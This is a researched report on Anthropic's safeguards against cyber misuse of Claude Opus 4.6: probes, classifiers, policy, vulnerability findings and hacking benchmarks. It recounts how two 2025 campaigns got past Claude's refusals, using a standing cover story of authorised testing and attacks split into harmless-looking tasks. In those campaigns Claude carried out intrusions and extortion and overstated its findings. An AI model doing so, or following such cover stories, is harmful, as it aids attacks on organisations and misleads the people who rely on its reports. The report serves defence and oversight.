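# Anthropic's safeguards against cyber misuse of Claude Opus 4.6

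## Terms and safeguards before February 2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that write text and computer code on request and can operate other software. On 5 February 2026 it released Claude Opus 4.6 and announced that the model had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. People can use the same skill to break into computers, so Anthropic also announced safeguards against such misuse. It introduced activation probes, which are small detectors that read the model's internal numerical state while it writes, revised its enforcement procedures, and said it might block harmful traffic as it happens. Anthropic already had protections before this release, but two hacking campaigns had got past them in 2025.

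### Vulnerabilities, exploits and dual use

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make software misbehave. Suppose a photo viewer sets aside memory for a 64-character caption. Each picture file states the length of its own caption, and the viewer copies that many characters without checking that they fit. A 200-character caption then spills into the neighbouring memory and overwrites what the viewer kept there. Programmers call this memory corruption, a term for any flaw that lets a program alter memory it shouldn't. Usually the viewer just crashes. But the neighbouring memory may determine which instruction the program runs next, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can sometimes take control of the viewer and, through it, the computer.

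A picture file that does this is an exploit, meaning working code or input that uses a vulnerability to compromise a system. Writing an exploit is often harder than finding the flaw, because modern operating systems make the effects of corrupted memory difficult to control. Fixing the flaw is easy by comparison. The viewer's developers add a line that rejects any caption over 64 characters and release the corrected version as a patch. Until the developers learn of the flaw, it is called a zero-day because they have had zero days to fix it. Even after the patch is released, users who have not installed it remain at risk, and an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

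Fuzzing is a standard way to find such flaws. A testing program feeds the viewer millions of random or slightly altered pictures and records which ones crash it. Fuzzing would probably find the caption flaw quickly. It does worse with flaws that appear only when several unlikely conditions hold at once. To find those, people have traditionally had to read the code and reason about it, which a language model can also do.

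It is hard to tell from the search alone why someone is looking for a flaw. The viewer's developer, a contracted tester and a thief would all look for the missing check in the same place, and any of them might write a trial exploit to confirm the flaw. Security specialists call this work dual use because it serves both defenders and attackers. An AI company that granted every request to look for vulnerabilities would help thieves, but refusing them all would turn away the people who repair the flaws.

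### How Anthropic policed misuse

A company that runs a model on its own computers, as Anthropic does, can act against misuse at several points. It can set rules for its customers, train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen traffic automatically, penalize users who break the rules, and control who gets an account.

These measures all have known weaknesses. Rules restrain only people who mind losing their access. A model trained to refuse harmful requests has to recognise the harm from what it is shown, so a user can get past the refusal with a false explanation. Automatic screening covers far more text than staff could read, but it also flags some legitimate work as misuse. Bans usually come after the misuse, and the banned user may return under another name.

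Anthropic's Safeguards team does most of this work. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team writes the company's Usage Policy, advises on the model's training, tests new models before release, and detects and acts on violations afterwards. It detects violations with classifiers, which here are versions of Claude instructed or specially trained to recognise one type of violation each. They run during the conversation. Because they process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), Anthropic must limit both the computing power they use and their interference with harmless conversations.

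Well before Opus 4.6, Anthropic's system could intervene in real time when a classifier detected a likely attempt to write malware, by adding instructions that steer Claude's answer. Anthropic wrote that the system could also stop Claude from responding entirely "in a narrow set of cases", but did not specify which cases.

Single messages often look innocent, so the team also used hierarchical summarisation to detect cyber misuse. Software summarised each interaction, then examined an account's summaries together for behaviour that appeared harmful only when combined. Threat Intelligence, a group of investigators within Safeguards, looked for serious abuse that the automatic systems had missed. They followed up unusual spikes in account activity, compared Anthropic's data with outside reports and watched forums where hackers meet.

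Under its *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect in June of that year, Anthropic could throttle, suspend or terminate a customer's access. By August 2025 the Safeguards team was also issuing warnings and reserving termination for severe cases. The main access controls, also in the 2024 policy, barred customers from providing access to people in countries Anthropic does not serve, spreading malicious activity across several accounts, or returning through a different account after a ban.

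The 2024 policy covered hacking only briefly. It had two general lines against unauthorised access and breaches of computer security, under a heading about privacy, and it included malware in a list of fraudulent practices. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a fuller treatment, effective from 15 September. By then Anthropic was selling agents, tools through which the model carries out long tasks with little supervision, and it feared that they would let people commit abuse on a larger scale. It referred to cases in its first threat report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). The new section listed prohibited attacks on computers, networks and infrastructure. Techedt's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* gives the section's title as "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems". Anthropic said it would continue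 to support security work such as "discovering vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent".

Under that rule, the developer of the photo viewer or a tester the developer has hired may ask Claude to search the viewer's code, but a stranger may not use Claude to probe someone else's server. The distinction follows ordinary practice in the security trade, but Anthropic usually cannot see whether the owner has agreed, and neither the model nor a classifier can easily check a user's claim of permission. The attackers in both campaigns that Anthropic uncovered in 2025 made such a claim.

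### The "vibe hacking" extortion case

Anthropic described the first campaign, tracked as GTG-2002, in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August. A criminal used Claude Code, which lets the model write and run code on the user's machine, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. Security researchers had started to call this method "vibe hacking". Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations that the operation might have affected in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Gizmodo reported that the whole operation lasted over three months. It also reported that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the culprit appeared to be one person outside the United States.

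Claude Code took part in nearly every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, gathered login details, helped the criminal move through victims' networks and disguised malicious programs as ordinary Microsoft tools. It then sorted the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

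Anthropic reported that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take, but gave no percentage for the model's share of the work. It later described the humans in this operation as "very much still in the loop". To get past the model's training, the criminal kept a file of standing instructions that Claude Code consulted throughout. The file contained a cover story about authorised security testing under official support contracts.

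Anthropic (2025) wrote in its public summary of the case that it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. By then, the criminal had already stolen the data and sent ransom demands. Anthropic also developed a classifier for this type of activity, added another detection method and passed technical details to the authorities. It did not disclose what had led to the discovery, so the case is poor evidence about which protections worked.

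### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the second campaign in mid-September 2025, around the time the new cyber rules came into force. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

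Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave the fullest account of the attribution and detection in testimony to Congress in December 2025. The prepared statement appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic blamed China with high confidence, based on the network the attackers used to hide their traffic, their choice of targets, and working hours that matched the Chinese day, including the lunch break and national holidays. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus".

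The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code. A human operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical tasks and assigned them to separate instances of Claude, which ran common, freely available security tools. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. In one sequence that Anthropic reconstructed, Claude spent between one and four hours scanning a target, finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit for it and gaining initial access. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the next step.

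Anthropic estimated from the volume and speed of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scanning to attack, whether to use stolen logins and which data to take. In a shorter post of the same title, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. That post first gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic later corrected to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. Graham compared the model's contribution to the work of a ten-person team under one manager. However, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported logins that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. None of its techniques was new to security specialists.

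Several outsiders doubted that the operation was as autonomous as claimed. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, said it looked like "a hybrid model" under human direction. She found the 90 per cent figure hard to accept because the model needed so much correction. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks themselves were trivial but found it alarming that their coordination was largely automatic.

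TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that other defenders could use to recognise the same intruders.

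Mitrokotsa's description is close to Anthropic's, in which people also approve every major step, so much of this dispute is about the number. Anthropic published no calculation behind it, and it is best read as the company's estimate from its own logs. The attack was divided into harmless-looking tasks, which partly answers Tentler, because Claude never received the whole plan, which it might have refused. Beaumont's objection is harder to answer, because although Graham testified that Anthropic had shared the indicators with partners, including other AI developers, the public still cannot check the account.

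The attackers' cover story and small tasks got around the model's training, and would also have made the requests look milder to any classifier that judged them one at a time. The group presumably made the account-level summaries less effective too by spreading the work over many accounts. Anthropic detected the attackers within two weeks of their first confirmed offensive activity. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic ran several systems for spotting suspicious activity, including cyber classifiers and YARA rules, which are patterns that security analysts write to recognise known malicious material. One of these systems, which Graham did not identify, raised an alarm, and staff began to investigate at once. Over the next ten days they banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

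Two weeks is quick for espionage, but Claude had needed only hours to get from a first scan to a foothold, so review after the fact could limit such a campaign but not prevent its first break-ins. Anthropic responded by improving its cyber classifiers and starting work on early detection of autonomous attacks. It cited both campaigns again in its *System Card* (2026), the report on abilities and risks that accompanied Opus 4.6, and warned that the threat might change as models became more autonomous and more capable in cybersecurity.

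## Why Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 needed more protection

Anthropic based its warning mainly on Opus 4.6's results in tests before its release. The model found hundreds of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and it scored so well on the company's hacking exercises that they were no longer informative. No rule required Anthropic to respond with new safeguards. Later experiments showed that the model was far worse at writing exploits than at finding flaws.

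### How the model found 500 flaws

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic, described the search in a post on the day of the release. They put Claude in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest versions of various open-source projects, ordinary utilities such as the Python programming language, and the debuggers and fuzzers that security researchers use. They gave it no special instructions for using these tools and did not build a harness, which is surrounding software that would have guided the search with specialist knowledge. Many people with a Claude account could copy a set-up this simple, so the result is better evidence of what ordinary customers could do than one that depended on months of expert preparation.

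Some of the projects had already undergone years of fuzzing, totaling millions of processor hours. Claude still found serious flaws in them, including a few that had gone unnoticed for decades.

The search concentrated on memory corruption because it is fairly easy to confirm. Language models sometimes report bugs that don't exist, and the volunteers who maintain much open-source software waste time on these reports. Memory corruption usually crashes the program, and when it doesn't, a tool called an address sanitizer can detect that the program has accessed memory it shouldn't. Logic errors are harder to confirm because the program goes on running normally, even if it shows a private file to the wrong person, for example. The count of 500 therefore gives little idea of how well the model finds logic errors.

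Claude reviewed the crashes, removed duplicates and ranked the rest by importance. Anthropic's security researchers then confirmed each early finding and wrote the patches by hand. The company brought in outside researchers as the number of findings grew. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, which first reported the story, also said that a staff member or outside researcher had validated every finding.

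### The CGIF bug

CGIF, one of the three examples that Anthropic published, is a library that other programs use to write GIF images. The GIF format uses a compression method called LZW. An LZW encoder reads the pixels in order and builds a dictionary of the sequences it has already processed. When a sequence appears again, the encoder writes a single code for the whole sequence instead of one code per pixel. The dictionary has a fixed size, so when it fills up, the encoder writes a "clear" code and resets the dictionary.

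CGIF has to set aside memory for these codes in advance. For the worst case, with no repetition, its formula allowed for one code per pixel, plus a clear code at the start and an end code. According to Anthropic's public record of the flaw, *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026), the formula left out the extra clear codes that the encoder writes whenever the dictionary fills.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with no repetition, and the dictionary fills after every 4,000 codes. CGIF reserves room for 10,002 codes. The encoder writes one clear code at the start, 10,000 codes for the pixels, another clear code each of the two times the dictionary fills, and an end code, which makes 10,004. The last two spill into neighbouring memory, as the long caption did in the photo viewer.

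A fuzzer would be unlikely to produce an image that triggers the overflow, because almost nothing in the image can repeat while the dictionary fills. Even in random noise, some pairs of pixels recur by chance, and each recurrence saves a code. One saved code makes up for one extra clear code, so both random noise and ordinary pictures fit in the space provided. Some fuzzers track which parts of a program they have exercised and look for inputs that reach new ones, but that is little help here, because many large images make the encoder clear its dictionary harmlessly. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that testers could run every line and branch of CGIF and still miss the flaw. Claude found it by working out how a full dictionary affects the size of the output, and then demonstrated that it was real.

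Anthropic's later record of the bug contradicts this account on two points. There, Anthropic credits the discovery to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it later kept from general release, and describes the flaw as found by analysing the code and not yet reproduced by running it. Neither account explains the difference. The flaw was real, since a patch came out on 19 January 2026, the day Anthropic reported it and a month after the model found it. But if Mythos Preview found it, the most striking of the published examples is not evidence about Opus 4.6.

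### Two other cases and an outside check

In the other two cases, Claude first tried fuzzing and then reading through the code, and neither worked. For Ghostscript, which processes PostScript and PDF documents, it searched the history of changes to the software, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that used the same function without the same protection. For OpenSC, which handles data from smart cards, it searched for commands that join pieces of text without checking whether the result will fit. Existing fuzzers had seldom reached the vulnerable line because many conditions had to hold first.

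Two weeks after the announcement, Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, looked up all three flaws on a security mailing list. None appeared to have a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track a known flaw. Malcolm wondered whether the maintainers disagreed with Anthropic about how much the bugs mattered, but the missing numbers are weak evidence for that because maintainers often fix a flaw without publishing a formal notice. More worryingly, Malcolm also noted that only the CGIF fix had reached a released version, although Anthropic had described all three flaws as patched. Anyone could read the Ghostscript and OpenSC fixes in the public code while people who relied on official releases were still running the faulty versions.

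The public cannot check the 500 findings as a group. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dashboard of the flaws that all its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched at least 629. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 94.2 per cent to be real. This is good evidence that Claude's findings are usually real, but the totals include flaws found by stronger models and do not show what happened to the original 500.

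A flaw's severity is harder to verify than its existence. The only severity rating on record for the CGIF bug is Claude's own.

### Scores on hacking tests

In the system card, Anthropic reported results on two public benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 challenges from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran 37 of them, omitting three because of technical problems and lack of time. On a single attempt, Opus 4.6 succeeded 93 per cent of the time on average, compared with 79 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and 60 per cent for the smaller Sonnet 4.5. Given 30 attempts at each challenge, Opus 4.6 solved about 100 per cent of them.

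Allowing 30 attempts means a model can score well even if it usually fails. If it has a one-in-ten chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 30 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. The measure is still relevant to misuse, because an attacker who can check automatically whether an exploit works can keep trying. The single-attempt score is more relevant when an attacker gets only one chance before the victim notices.

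CyberGym is closer to real security work. In each of its 1,507 tasks, the model is given a description of a known vulnerability in a real open-source project and has to reproduce it. With one attempt at each task, Opus 4.6 reproduced 66.6 per cent of the vulnerabilities, up from 51.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 29.8 per cent for Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had "saturated" all of the company's current cyber evaluations, meaning that its scores were so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from an even stronger one. If Opus 4.6 scores 93 per cent on Cybench and its successor scores 98, the successor might be slightly better at hacking or vastly better. Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use these benchmarks to track progress, and that it would put its effort into harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse. *Measuring LLMs’ ability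 to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic later wanted to measure how well Mythos Preview wrote exploits, no existing public benchmark was hard enough.

"Saturated" describes Cybench well, but it is an odd word for CyberGym, where the model failed a third of the tasks. It also describes the test more than the model. Among the types of challenge it tested, Anthropic treated the network exercises, which involve breaking into several connected machines, as key indicators of catastrophic risk. Opus 4.6 solved them all, but the card lists only one easy and three medium network challenges, and "medium" means roughly an hour and a half to four hours of work for one skilled person. Real intrusions into well-defended organisations can take much longer. The model did less well on challenges that required taking over software on a remote server, solving five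 out of seven.

Anthropic's staff also tested the model in their own mock attacks. They found it noticeably more capable than Opus 4.5 and saw signs of abilities they had not expected until later, but it "failed at many of the hardest and most advanced tasks". The card does not describe those tasks, so readers cannot tell how far the model fell short.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models, assessed Opus 4.6 over one week. CAISI and other government partners gave the model hundreds of challenges to solve alone and had it help security experts with real tasks. Some sessions lasted several days. The tests revealed new vulnerabilities in open-source and closed-source software, which CAISI was to report to the people responsible for the software. This evidence from outside Anthropic supports the company's main claim and extends it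 to closed-source software, which the 500 findings did not cover. However, the card does not give the number or severity of the vulnerabilities revealed in CAISI's tests.

### The attacks Anthropic had in mind

The system card describes two threat models, or ways someone might use Claude to cause harm. One concerns the number of attacks. AI could help unskilled criminals attack poorly defended targets, let elite hackers run many more operations at once, or cause a large rise in small attacks. For that to happen, the model has to automate or greatly speed up the work. The "vibe hacking" case of 2025 already fitted this description fairly well.

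The other threat model concerns skill. An AI system might carry out very advanced, multi-step operations by itself. A state with few resources could then act like one of the world's best hacking groups and cause a catastrophe, and states that already have such groups could expand their operations. Anthropic thought this would most likely happen through AI that was expert or superhuman at finding new vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them.

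The 500 findings are better evidence for the second danger than for the first. Criminals who go after poorly defended targets can often get in with stolen passwords or old flaws that the victim never patched, so they may gain more from a model that automates routine work than from one that finds zero-days. A state would value new zero-days highly, but it would also need working exploits for them, and there was little evidence at launch about the model's ability to write those.

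### Why the decision was discretionary

Anthropic's main commitment on dangerous abilities is its Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, which ties protections to what its models can do. Version 2.2 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025), which was in force when Opus 4.6 came out, set capability thresholds in two areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the automation of AI research. Once a model reaches a threshold, Anthropic must apply a stated set of protections. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use one of these weapons, the policy calls for the AI Safety Level 3 standard, which includes safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model.

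The policy had no such threshold for hacking. It listed "Cyber Operations", defined as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, among the abilities that needed further investigation. Anthropic promised to consult experts, test its models before or after release and document important results. It said only that it would consider limiting access to some users or releasing a model in stages. The policy said stricter protections might prove unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same abilities.

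Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under AI Safety Level 3, but in that version of the RSP, the weapons threshold triggered the level's safeguards against misuse. According to the system card, the RSP set no formal cyber threshold at any safety level. Anthropic could therefore have released the model without cyber safeguards and still complied with the policy. It added them because its staff judged the model's abilities to be worrying.

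With no cyber threshold in place, waiting for one would have been a poor plan, but a discretionary decision leaves outsiders with little to hold the company to. Where a threshold did require Level 3 safeguards, Anthropic had to assess whether they could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. It set no such standard for cyber safeguards, nor any minimum they had to meet. It is also not obvious that Opus 4.6 would have crossed a threshold based on the policy's own description, which mentions "novel zero-day exploit chains". An exploit chain combines several flaws into a complete attack, whereas Anthropic's announcement was about individual flaws.

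Anthropic (2026) replaced version 2.2 with a complete rewrite on 24 February, 19 days after the release.

### Finding flaws in Firefox and exploiting them

A more direct test of how dangerous the model was came the following month. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) described two weeks of work with Mozilla. They wanted a harder test than CyberGym because, they wrote, Opus 4.5 was "close to solving all tasks" in it by late 2025. That is difficult to reconcile with the 51.0 per cent in the system card. Repeated attempts at each task might account for the difference, but the post does not include a score.

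Claude reported its first new flaw in Firefox after 20 minutes. By the time the researchers had confirmed it and sent it to Mozilla, Claude had found another 50 inputs that crashed the browser's code. Mozilla encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk, without first checking whether each crash mattered for security. Claude eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files, and the team submitted 112 reports. These led to 22 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which Mozilla rated 14 as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in all of 2025. This study is smaller than the one that produced the 500 findings, but it is firmer evidence that Opus 4.6 could find serious flaws in well-tested software, because Mozilla made the ratings.

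The researchers then asked Claude to write exploits for the flaws they had submitted. To succeed, Claude had to read a file on the target machine and write its contents to another file, which code from a web page should never be able to do. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues reported in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (2026) that they ran the test about 350 times on dozens of bugs, with varying hints about where to look, at a cost of roughly $4,000 in usage fees. Claude turned a vulnerability into an exploit in only two cases.

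Both exploits were crude and worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's defences, most importantly the sandbox. A sandbox confines the code from a web page so that an attacker who takes control of that code still cannot reach the rest of the computer. To attack a real Firefox user, a hacker would have needed at least one more flaw to escape the sandbox, and Claude was not yet writing exploits of that kind.

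The two exploits cost $4,000, or about $2,000 each, which many criminals could afford, but they would not have worked on a normal browser, and this protected Firefox users. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that the model was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders the advantage. The researchers doubted that this would last very long.

They also warned that the test had measured a "capability floor", because a determined attacker with better tools or more patience might get more out of the same model. However, the hints and the missing sandbox made the task easier than a real attack, and the researchers suspected that the flaw they analysed was unusually easy to exploit. The result was still a clear change from earlier models. The team repeated the experiment with five other Claude models, including Opus 4.5, and none produced an exploit.

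Later tests confirmed that Opus 4.6 was weak at this work. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported results from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known vulnerabilities in browser code, the Linux operating system and other open-source software. With two hours for each task and security defences switched off, Opus 4.6 exploited the intended vulnerability in 15 cases, or less than 2 per cent, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview.

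Opus 4.6 could also make some use of patches, which show an attacker where the flaw was. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several Claude models 18 recent security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. They turned Anthropic's safeguards off and again tested the engine outside the full browser. Opus 4.6 built one working exploit and Mythos Preview built eight. These fixes typically reached users 19 days after appearing in Mozilla's public code. When Malcolm looked up the Ghostscript and OpenSC fixes, they too were public but not yet in a released version.

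## What Anthropic announced on 5 February 2026

Anthropic described its new cyber safeguards in three documents on the day it released Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues' post about the 500 flaws covers the safeguards in three paragraphs near the end. The launch post has only a few sentences on them. The system card, which is more than 200 pages long, has one paragraph on them in its chapter on cyber tests and a remark near the front about "enhanced monitoring". The three accounts total fewer than 600 words. They differ on how soon blocking might start and whether it would interfere with legitimate work.

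### Measures in place and measures in prospect

The new detectors were activation probes. Carlini and colleagues described them as the core of "a new layer of detection" for the Safeguards team. Anthropic had created new probes for cybersecurity "to better track and understand the potential misuse" of Claude. Of the three accounts, only the launch post includes the number of new probes, which was six. In the card, Anthropic mentioned only "efficient probes for faster detection".

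A probe only detects misuse. It produces a score, and the misuse continues until a person or another program acts on that score. Anthropic also did not explicitly say that the probes were running on customers' conversations. It wrote in the two posts that it had "created" or "developed" them, and in the card that it was still "implementing" new safeguards. But in the launch post it also wrote that it had "applied" new safeguards and gave the probes as its example, so they were probably in use from the first day.

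Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was also updating its enforcement procedures so that the Safeguards team could use the probes' results. In their post and in the system card, the company wrote that it was widening the range of actions it took against misuse. By 2025 it could already warn, throttle, suspend or ban a customer, or add instructions that steered Claude's answer. The only new action it named in any of the three February documents was real-time intervention, including "blocking traffic we detect as malicious", which it wrote that it "may" introduce.

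| Measure | Status on 5 February | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber probes | In place | They track misuse as the model writes; the launch post gives their number as six |
| Enforcement procedures | Being changed | Staff will use the probes' results |
| Range of actions against misuse | Being changed | It is growing, but blocking is the only example |
| Real-time blocking | Possible | Anthropic "may" introduce it; the launch post adds "in the near future" |

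In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it could stop Claude from responding in a narrow set of cases. The February documents raised the prospect of blocking responses to cyber traffic in particular. Because Anthropic did not specify the earlier cases, it is hard to tell how large a step this would have been.

Anthropic revised the system card on four dates up to 6 March, mostly to correct benchmark scores, but left the paragraph on safeguards as it was at launch, including the word "may".

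### The friction that blocking would cause

Carlini and colleagues conceded that blocking "will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". Anthropic wrote in the system card that blocking "may" create such friction. In the launch post, the document most customers would have read, Anthropic mentioned possible blocking but not the friction.

The stronger wording is more accurate because dual-use work makes some mistakes unavoidable. A system that blocks a thief's request for an exploit will sometimes block the same request from a legitimate tester. Suppose a company hires a tester to examine the photo viewer described earlier, the tester asks Claude for an exploit that confirms the flaw, and a probe flags the response. If the flag only alerts a reviewer, the reviewer can read the conversation and dismiss the flag, and the tester may never know. If the flag stops the response,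 the tester's work halts before anyone has checked whether it was legitimate.

Anthropic's own search for flaws shows how close defensive work can come to an attack. After Claude found the Ghostscript bug, it built a file that crashed the program, which proved the bug was real. Maintainers want this kind of proof, but an attacker would start with the same file. Anthropic did not report whether any of this work triggered its new probes.

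Carlini and colleagues wrote that they wanted to work with the security researchers affected by the problem "to find ways to address it as it arises". In the card, Anthropic similarly said it intended to help defenders while countering misuse. Neither passage includes a timetable, a named partner or an address for complaints, and "as it arises" suggests that researchers would have to be blocked before the company addressed the problem.

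Anthropic also did not announce a vetting or access scheme through which professional testers could prove their identity in advance and face looser restrictions. OpenAI released a coding model on the same day with a trusted-access programme for vetted security professionals, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*. Logan Graham told Axios that Anthropic was looking for ways to bring Claude's ability to find flaws to the wider security community, possibly through new tools, but this would have given defenders a product rather than an exemption from the safeguards.

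Anthropic had no need to offer exemptions from its blocks in February, because the blocks did not exist yet. It later opened an application form, *Cyber Use Case*, for people whose legitimate work it was blocking. But testers already had some reason to want recognition in February, because the probes fed into enforcement, which could mean losing an account.

### How the press reported the plan

SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026) gave the most accurate account of the safeguards. It reported that the company was introducing probes and "may" also start blocking traffic. Its one error was to say that the company "may" also widen its range of actions, a change Carlini and colleagues had described as under way.

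Axios, which reported the story first, also kept the "may", writing that the new controls "may include implementing real-time detection tools that could block traffic" that Anthropic believed to be malicious. Read literally, this makes detection a future possibility as well as blocking, but Anthropic had already built the probes. Axios quoted the warning about friction in full.

Nolan made the opposite mistake in Fortune by leaving out the "may". He wrote that Anthropic was expanding its enforcement capabilities, "including the ability to block traffic identified as malicious". Most readers would conclude that Anthropic had started to block people or was about to, though the sentence can be defended because having an ability is different from using it. Nolan also wrote that the whole approach would create friction, whereas Carlini and colleagues had said so only of real-time intervention.

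Nolan also made a smaller change in the same article, describing the probes as flagging misuse "in real time", a phrase Anthropic used only for intervention. A probe takes its measurements while Claude is writing, but Anthropic's description would fit equally well if a reviewer read the resulting flag the next morning.

Fortune seems to have corrected a different error. A digest preserves what looks like an earlier version of the article, *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks*, which stated that nobody had explicitly told the model to look for flaws. In the current text, the researchers gave the model that goal and it chose its own methods. Both versions include the claim about blocking.

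Other outlets avoided the problem by giving less detail. The Hacker News (2026) said only that Anthropic would update its safeguards and introduce "additional guardrails". IT Brief New Zealand repeated the launch post's figure of six probes.

Because of these differences, a security professional who had read Fortune might have blamed the new blocking when Claude refused to help with a routine test. In February the model's own training was a likelier cause, since Anthropic had not announced any blocks of that kind.

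### What Anthropic did not disclose

Anthropic did not explain what each of the six probes detects. The phrase "different forms of potential misuse" suggests that each covers a different activity, but the company gave customers no examples in February. The work of the tester with the photo viewer would rarely trigger a probe for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, but it might trigger a probe for exploit writing every day. Anthropic's later help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, lists ransomware development and mass theft of data as examples of what the company blocks by default.

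Anthropic also published no error rates. Judging a detector requires knowing at least the share of misuse it misses and the share of legitimate work it flags. Either figure is useless alone, because a probe could miss no misuse by flagging every conversation, or flag no legitimate work by never flagging anything.

Carlini and colleagues referred to "cyber enforcement workflows" but did not describe what happens after a probe flags a conversation. The flag might add to a count that researchers study later, prompt software to summarise the account's recent activity, as Anthropic's older monitoring did, or lead straight to a suspension. They named the Safeguards team as the user of the probes, but did not say whether a person or another classifier reads each flagged conversation. If software could suspend an account without human review, a false positive might harm a tester more than a blocked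 response would.

Anthropic offered Opus 4.6 through its own website, its API (the connection that lets developers build the model into their own software) and all the major cloud platforms. It also did not say whether the probes ran in all of these places, or who would receive the flags when a customer used the model through another company's cloud. Some organisations have a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which Anthropic does not keep their conversations. A reviewer who got a flag from such a customer might have no conversation to read. This mattered later, when Anthropic made these organisations ineligible for the ordinary route to looser cyber blocks and told them to contact a sales representative.

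Anthropic also did not make clear whether the probes covered any model besides Opus 4.6. On 17 February it released Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was almost as good at hacking exercises. According to that model's system card, Sonnet 4.6 solved 90 per cent of the Cybench challenges on a single attempt, against 93 per cent for Opus 4.6. The two models solved the same number of challenges in each of the web, cryptography, reverse-engineering, remote-server and network categories. The card's chapter on cyber tests does not mention the probes. It refers readers to the Opus 4.6 card for the threat models, so Anthropic may have thought it unnecessary to describe the safeguards again. If Sonnet 4.6 lacked the probes, an attacker could have avoided them by switching models, with little loss of hacking ability.

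There is a fair argument for keeping some of this secret, because an attacker who knew exactly which activities the probes react to could test different phrasings until one got through. The argument is much weaker for the other omissions. Knowing the overall false positive rate, or whether a person reviews every suspension, would help an attacker little, but legitimate researchers needed that information to decide whether they could rely on Claude for their work.

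### The refusal test in Claude Code

The system card gives precise figures on how Opus 4.6 responds to malicious cyber requests, but they come from a test of the model's own refusals in Claude Code and are not evidence about the new safeguards.

The test has 49 prompts that ask for things Anthropic prohibits, such as malware, code for attacks that flood a website with traffic, or software for monitoring people without their consent. Another 61 prompts ask for things Claude should help with. Some of these requests are harmless and others are dual use, such as scanning a network, testing a website for vulnerabilities or analysing the results of a penetration test (a mock attack that the owner has authorised). Anthropic gave the model Claude Code's standard tools and ran each prompt 10 times.

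It then repeated the test with extra instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's request. Whenever Claude opened a file, the contents also came with a reminder to consider whether the file was malicious.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | The same, with additions | Permitted tasks completed | The same, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
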